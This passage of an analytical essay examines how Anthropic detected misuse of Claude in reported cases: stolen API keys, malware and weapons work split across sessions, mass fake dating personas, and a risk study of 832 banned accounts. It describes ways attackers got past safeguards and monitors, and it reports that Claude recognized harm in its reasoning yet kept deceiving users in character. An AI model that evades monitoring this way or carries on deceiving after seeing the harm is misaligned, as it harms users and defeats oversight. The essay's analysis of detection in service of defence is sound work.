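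The human operators mostly edited "skills", reusable files of instructions for Claude on how to carry out each workflow. Anthropic describes something similar in influence operations, where actors reused files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A monitor could search for such a file even when the individual steps keep changing, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it found GTG-20006 this way.

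GTG-50014 consists of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They used agents to find exposed credentials, break into companies and copy customer records. They also stole API keys for AI models during these intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

Anthropic reports that it detected and banned the affiliates' accounts, added measures against future misuse, and worked with authorities and victims. It doesn't say what led it to the accounts. It also doesn't say what ended the use of the stolen key, which could have been a monitor, the owner noticing the charges, or the attackers moving on. Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in another intrusion went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three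 hours.

A campaign by GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, lasted even longer, running for a month entirely on stolen keys. It broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The attacker's software rotated the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic again doesn't say how it discovered the activity. Two cases are weak evidence, but both fit the expectation that an attacker using a stolen key is hard to notice because the key comes with an honest customer's history.

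### Work split across sessions

The same report contains some field evidence on decomposition. GTG-30006, an Iranian actor, used free Claude.ai accounts to develop malware and fake login pages, presenting the work as harmless web-development jobs. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user later split the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how much less consistently, so readers can't calculate how much the splitting helped.

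A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude Code, each with its own role, to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It divided the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic says it identified the activity through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but this does not explain what prompted those investigations.

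In the most extreme case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake personas on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

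Better classifiers for single exchanges would not have helped much in this case. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. It doesn't confirm that those checks exposed this operation.

### Leads that Anthropic does name

For influence operations, Anthropic promises to explain how it found each case. Some explanations are no more specific than "internal detections", but others are useful. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and a warning from OpenAI about a returning offender on its own platform led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. Outside tips like these matter because a provider's own monitors may all miss the same activity.

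In a biology case from May 2026, the lead came from a classifier that blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had already blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military institute. The investigation uncovered the platform for biology researchers, described earlier, whose operator returned within days of a ban. The platform ran partly through a zero-data-retention service.

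Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that even then the company didn't know whether the research was meant for a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Detection timing varied widely in two older cases. In October 2024, automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean malware group had just created, before the group sent any prompts. The group abandoned the other two. Anthropic notes that the group used network addresses and domains that security researchers had already reported, so the checks probably matched the accounts to a known offender. In the other case, Clio, which groups conversations by topic, exposed a Russian-speaking malware developer. Samples of the developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the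 code. A periodic analysis of stored traffic would almost certainly have come too late to prevent that.

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable case in 2026 explaining how the company found an abusive customer's agents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presents case studies of scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence operations. The evidence on agents therefore comes almost entirely from one company.

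| What exposed the abuse | Case | What is known about time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Automated account checks | North Korean malware group | Banned before the first prompt |
| Classifier on one exchange | Biology research platform | Request blocked at once; age of the platform not stated |
| Aggregate analysis (Clio) | Russian-speaking malware developer | Not stated; malware was public within two hours |
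| Sustained activity; type of monitor not stated | Espionage against about 30 targets | Start date not stated; ten more days to map the operation |
| Threat hunting | Data extortion | Not stated; probably several weeks or more |
| Threat hunting | Campaign against Vietnamese targets | Up to nine months |
| Internal investigation; trigger not stated | Weapons software in Yemen | Not stated |
| Not stated | GTG-20006 | Not stated |
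| Not stated | GTG-50014 | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| Not stated | GTG-50029 | A month on stolen keys |
| Not stated | Dating-app personas | Not stated; at least two weeks of activity |

In the two fastest detections, Anthropic already knew what to look for, either a known group's infrastructure or a restricted subject. When the attackers' methods were new or their requests looked ordinary, detection depended on people or accumulated evidence and seems to have taken weeks or months.

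The table is a poor guide to typical detection times, though, because long campaigns have more chances to be found. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance each week of noticing a given campaign. They would find about 86% of campaigns that last nine months but only 10% of those that last two weeks. Most short campaigns would never appear in a report, and neither would long ones that the investigators kept missing. Anthropic also says it chose the 2026 cases for being notable and new, so they aren't a representative sample even of the abuse it caught.

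### What 832 banned accounts have in common

The study by Guru and colleagues relies less on striking examples. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity from these accounts onto MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary.

Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find the accounts, but the study doesn't separate their contributions or report how long detection took. Those figures would have been the most useful for judging Anthropic's monitoring. The sample also includes only accounts with enough recorded detail to map, so it probably overrepresents abusers who did a lot and hid it badly.

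The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings for the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply these parts, so an account that had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Addition still gives such an account a score above zero, which makes sense for a provider that wants to act before anyone gets hurt.

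Familiar warning signs were weak predictors of risk. The number of techniques an actor used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, and so accounted for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether people used the API, Claude Code or the chatbot also made no difference to risk.

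The best single marker was lateral movement (going from one machine to another inside a victim's network). The 54 actors who used Claude for this averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. But few actors did it, and the gap is modest, so a monitor that checked only for lateral movement would miss most of the dangerous accounts.

Guru and colleagues argue that the riskiest actors stand out by how they connect the steps of an attack. ATT&CK has no entries for an agent that runs a whole attack, decides where to go next, or acts without human direction. All 13,873 observations fitted existing categories, but those categories did not capture what made the espionage campaign exceptional. MITRE has since catalogued that campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. MITRE lists Claude's search for privileged accounts under the existing technique of account discovery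 and mentions the agent only in the comment beside it.

A classifier trained on examples of each listed technique learns to recognize individual steps, which can look exactly the same whether a human attacker or an agent takes them. Orchestration shows up in the order and speed of the steps and in who chooses the next one, so a monitor needs the whole session, or several sessions, to recognize it.

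Anthropic used the findings to update its classifiers and to extend its probes to behavior associated with high risk scores. It is also developing signals to detect multi-step execution and agents that choose their own next move or attack through connected tools. On its most capable models, it now blocks activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft in real time. These blocks work on individual requests, however, and the espionage group got as far as it did by making individual requests look legitimate. Anthropic doesn't report how much any of the changes improved recall.

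The study also found that the share of actors with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but this increase needs similar caution. Guru and colleagues attribute it partly to more actors using Claude inside networks they had already broken into, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The detection explanation deserves a lot of weight, because Anthropic introduced new cyber classifiers during the same year. If those classifiers were better at catching dangerous accounts, the share would have risen even if the abusers hadn't changed. The risk scores also draw on the output of Anthropic's own classifiers.

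### Criticism of the disclosures

The November 2025 report drew the strongest objections. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise (traces, such as malicious network addresses, that other organizations can use to check whether the same attacker has reached them). According to CyberScoop, he also said that the report gave outsiders little they could verify and that existing tools could already carry out the techniques it described. The Stack reports similar complaints that defenders could use little of the report. It also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

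LeCun's accusation is about motive, which can't be confirmed or refuted from the report. Beaumont's is easier to check, and he was right that indicators were missing. But their absence doesn't show that the campaign was invented or exaggerated. SC Media agrees, and lists evidence that would make the claims more convincing, including victims' statements, government confirmation and more detail on how Anthropic detected the attack.

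Anthropic gave no specific reason in that report for leaving the indicators out. It said it had notified affected organizations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some defenders may have received the indicators privately. It did give a reason for withholding the names of institutions, countries and biological agents in the biology cases of 2026. The people involved were working scientists, Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, and naming them could have endangered them. It sent some evidence about the dating apps directly to Apple and Google, whose app stores were affected. The study of 832 accounts uses anonymized data so that readers can't identify the actors.

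AI companies also have a reason to keep their detection methods secret, because abusers read these reports too. Anthropic has made this argument about the instructions for its summarizer. If Anthropic revealed exactly what counts as "sustained" activity, the next group could stay just below the threshold.

The September 2026 report answers part of the criticism, because many of its case studies include network addresses, domains or other indicators. Defenders can use these to recognize the attackers, but not to judge Anthropic's monitoring. The company still chooses the cases, describes its own performance and decides which failures to mention. The reports are more credible than pure publicity because they include some of those failures, such as the inconsistent safeguards against work split into smaller pieces and the banned operator who returned within days.

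Anthropic could disclose much more about each case without helping abusers: the dates of the first known harmful request, the first flag and the last ban, and the general type of monitor or lead behind that first flag. These details would not reveal a threshold or a classifier's instructions, and outsiders could use the dates to calculate how long real attacks went undetected.
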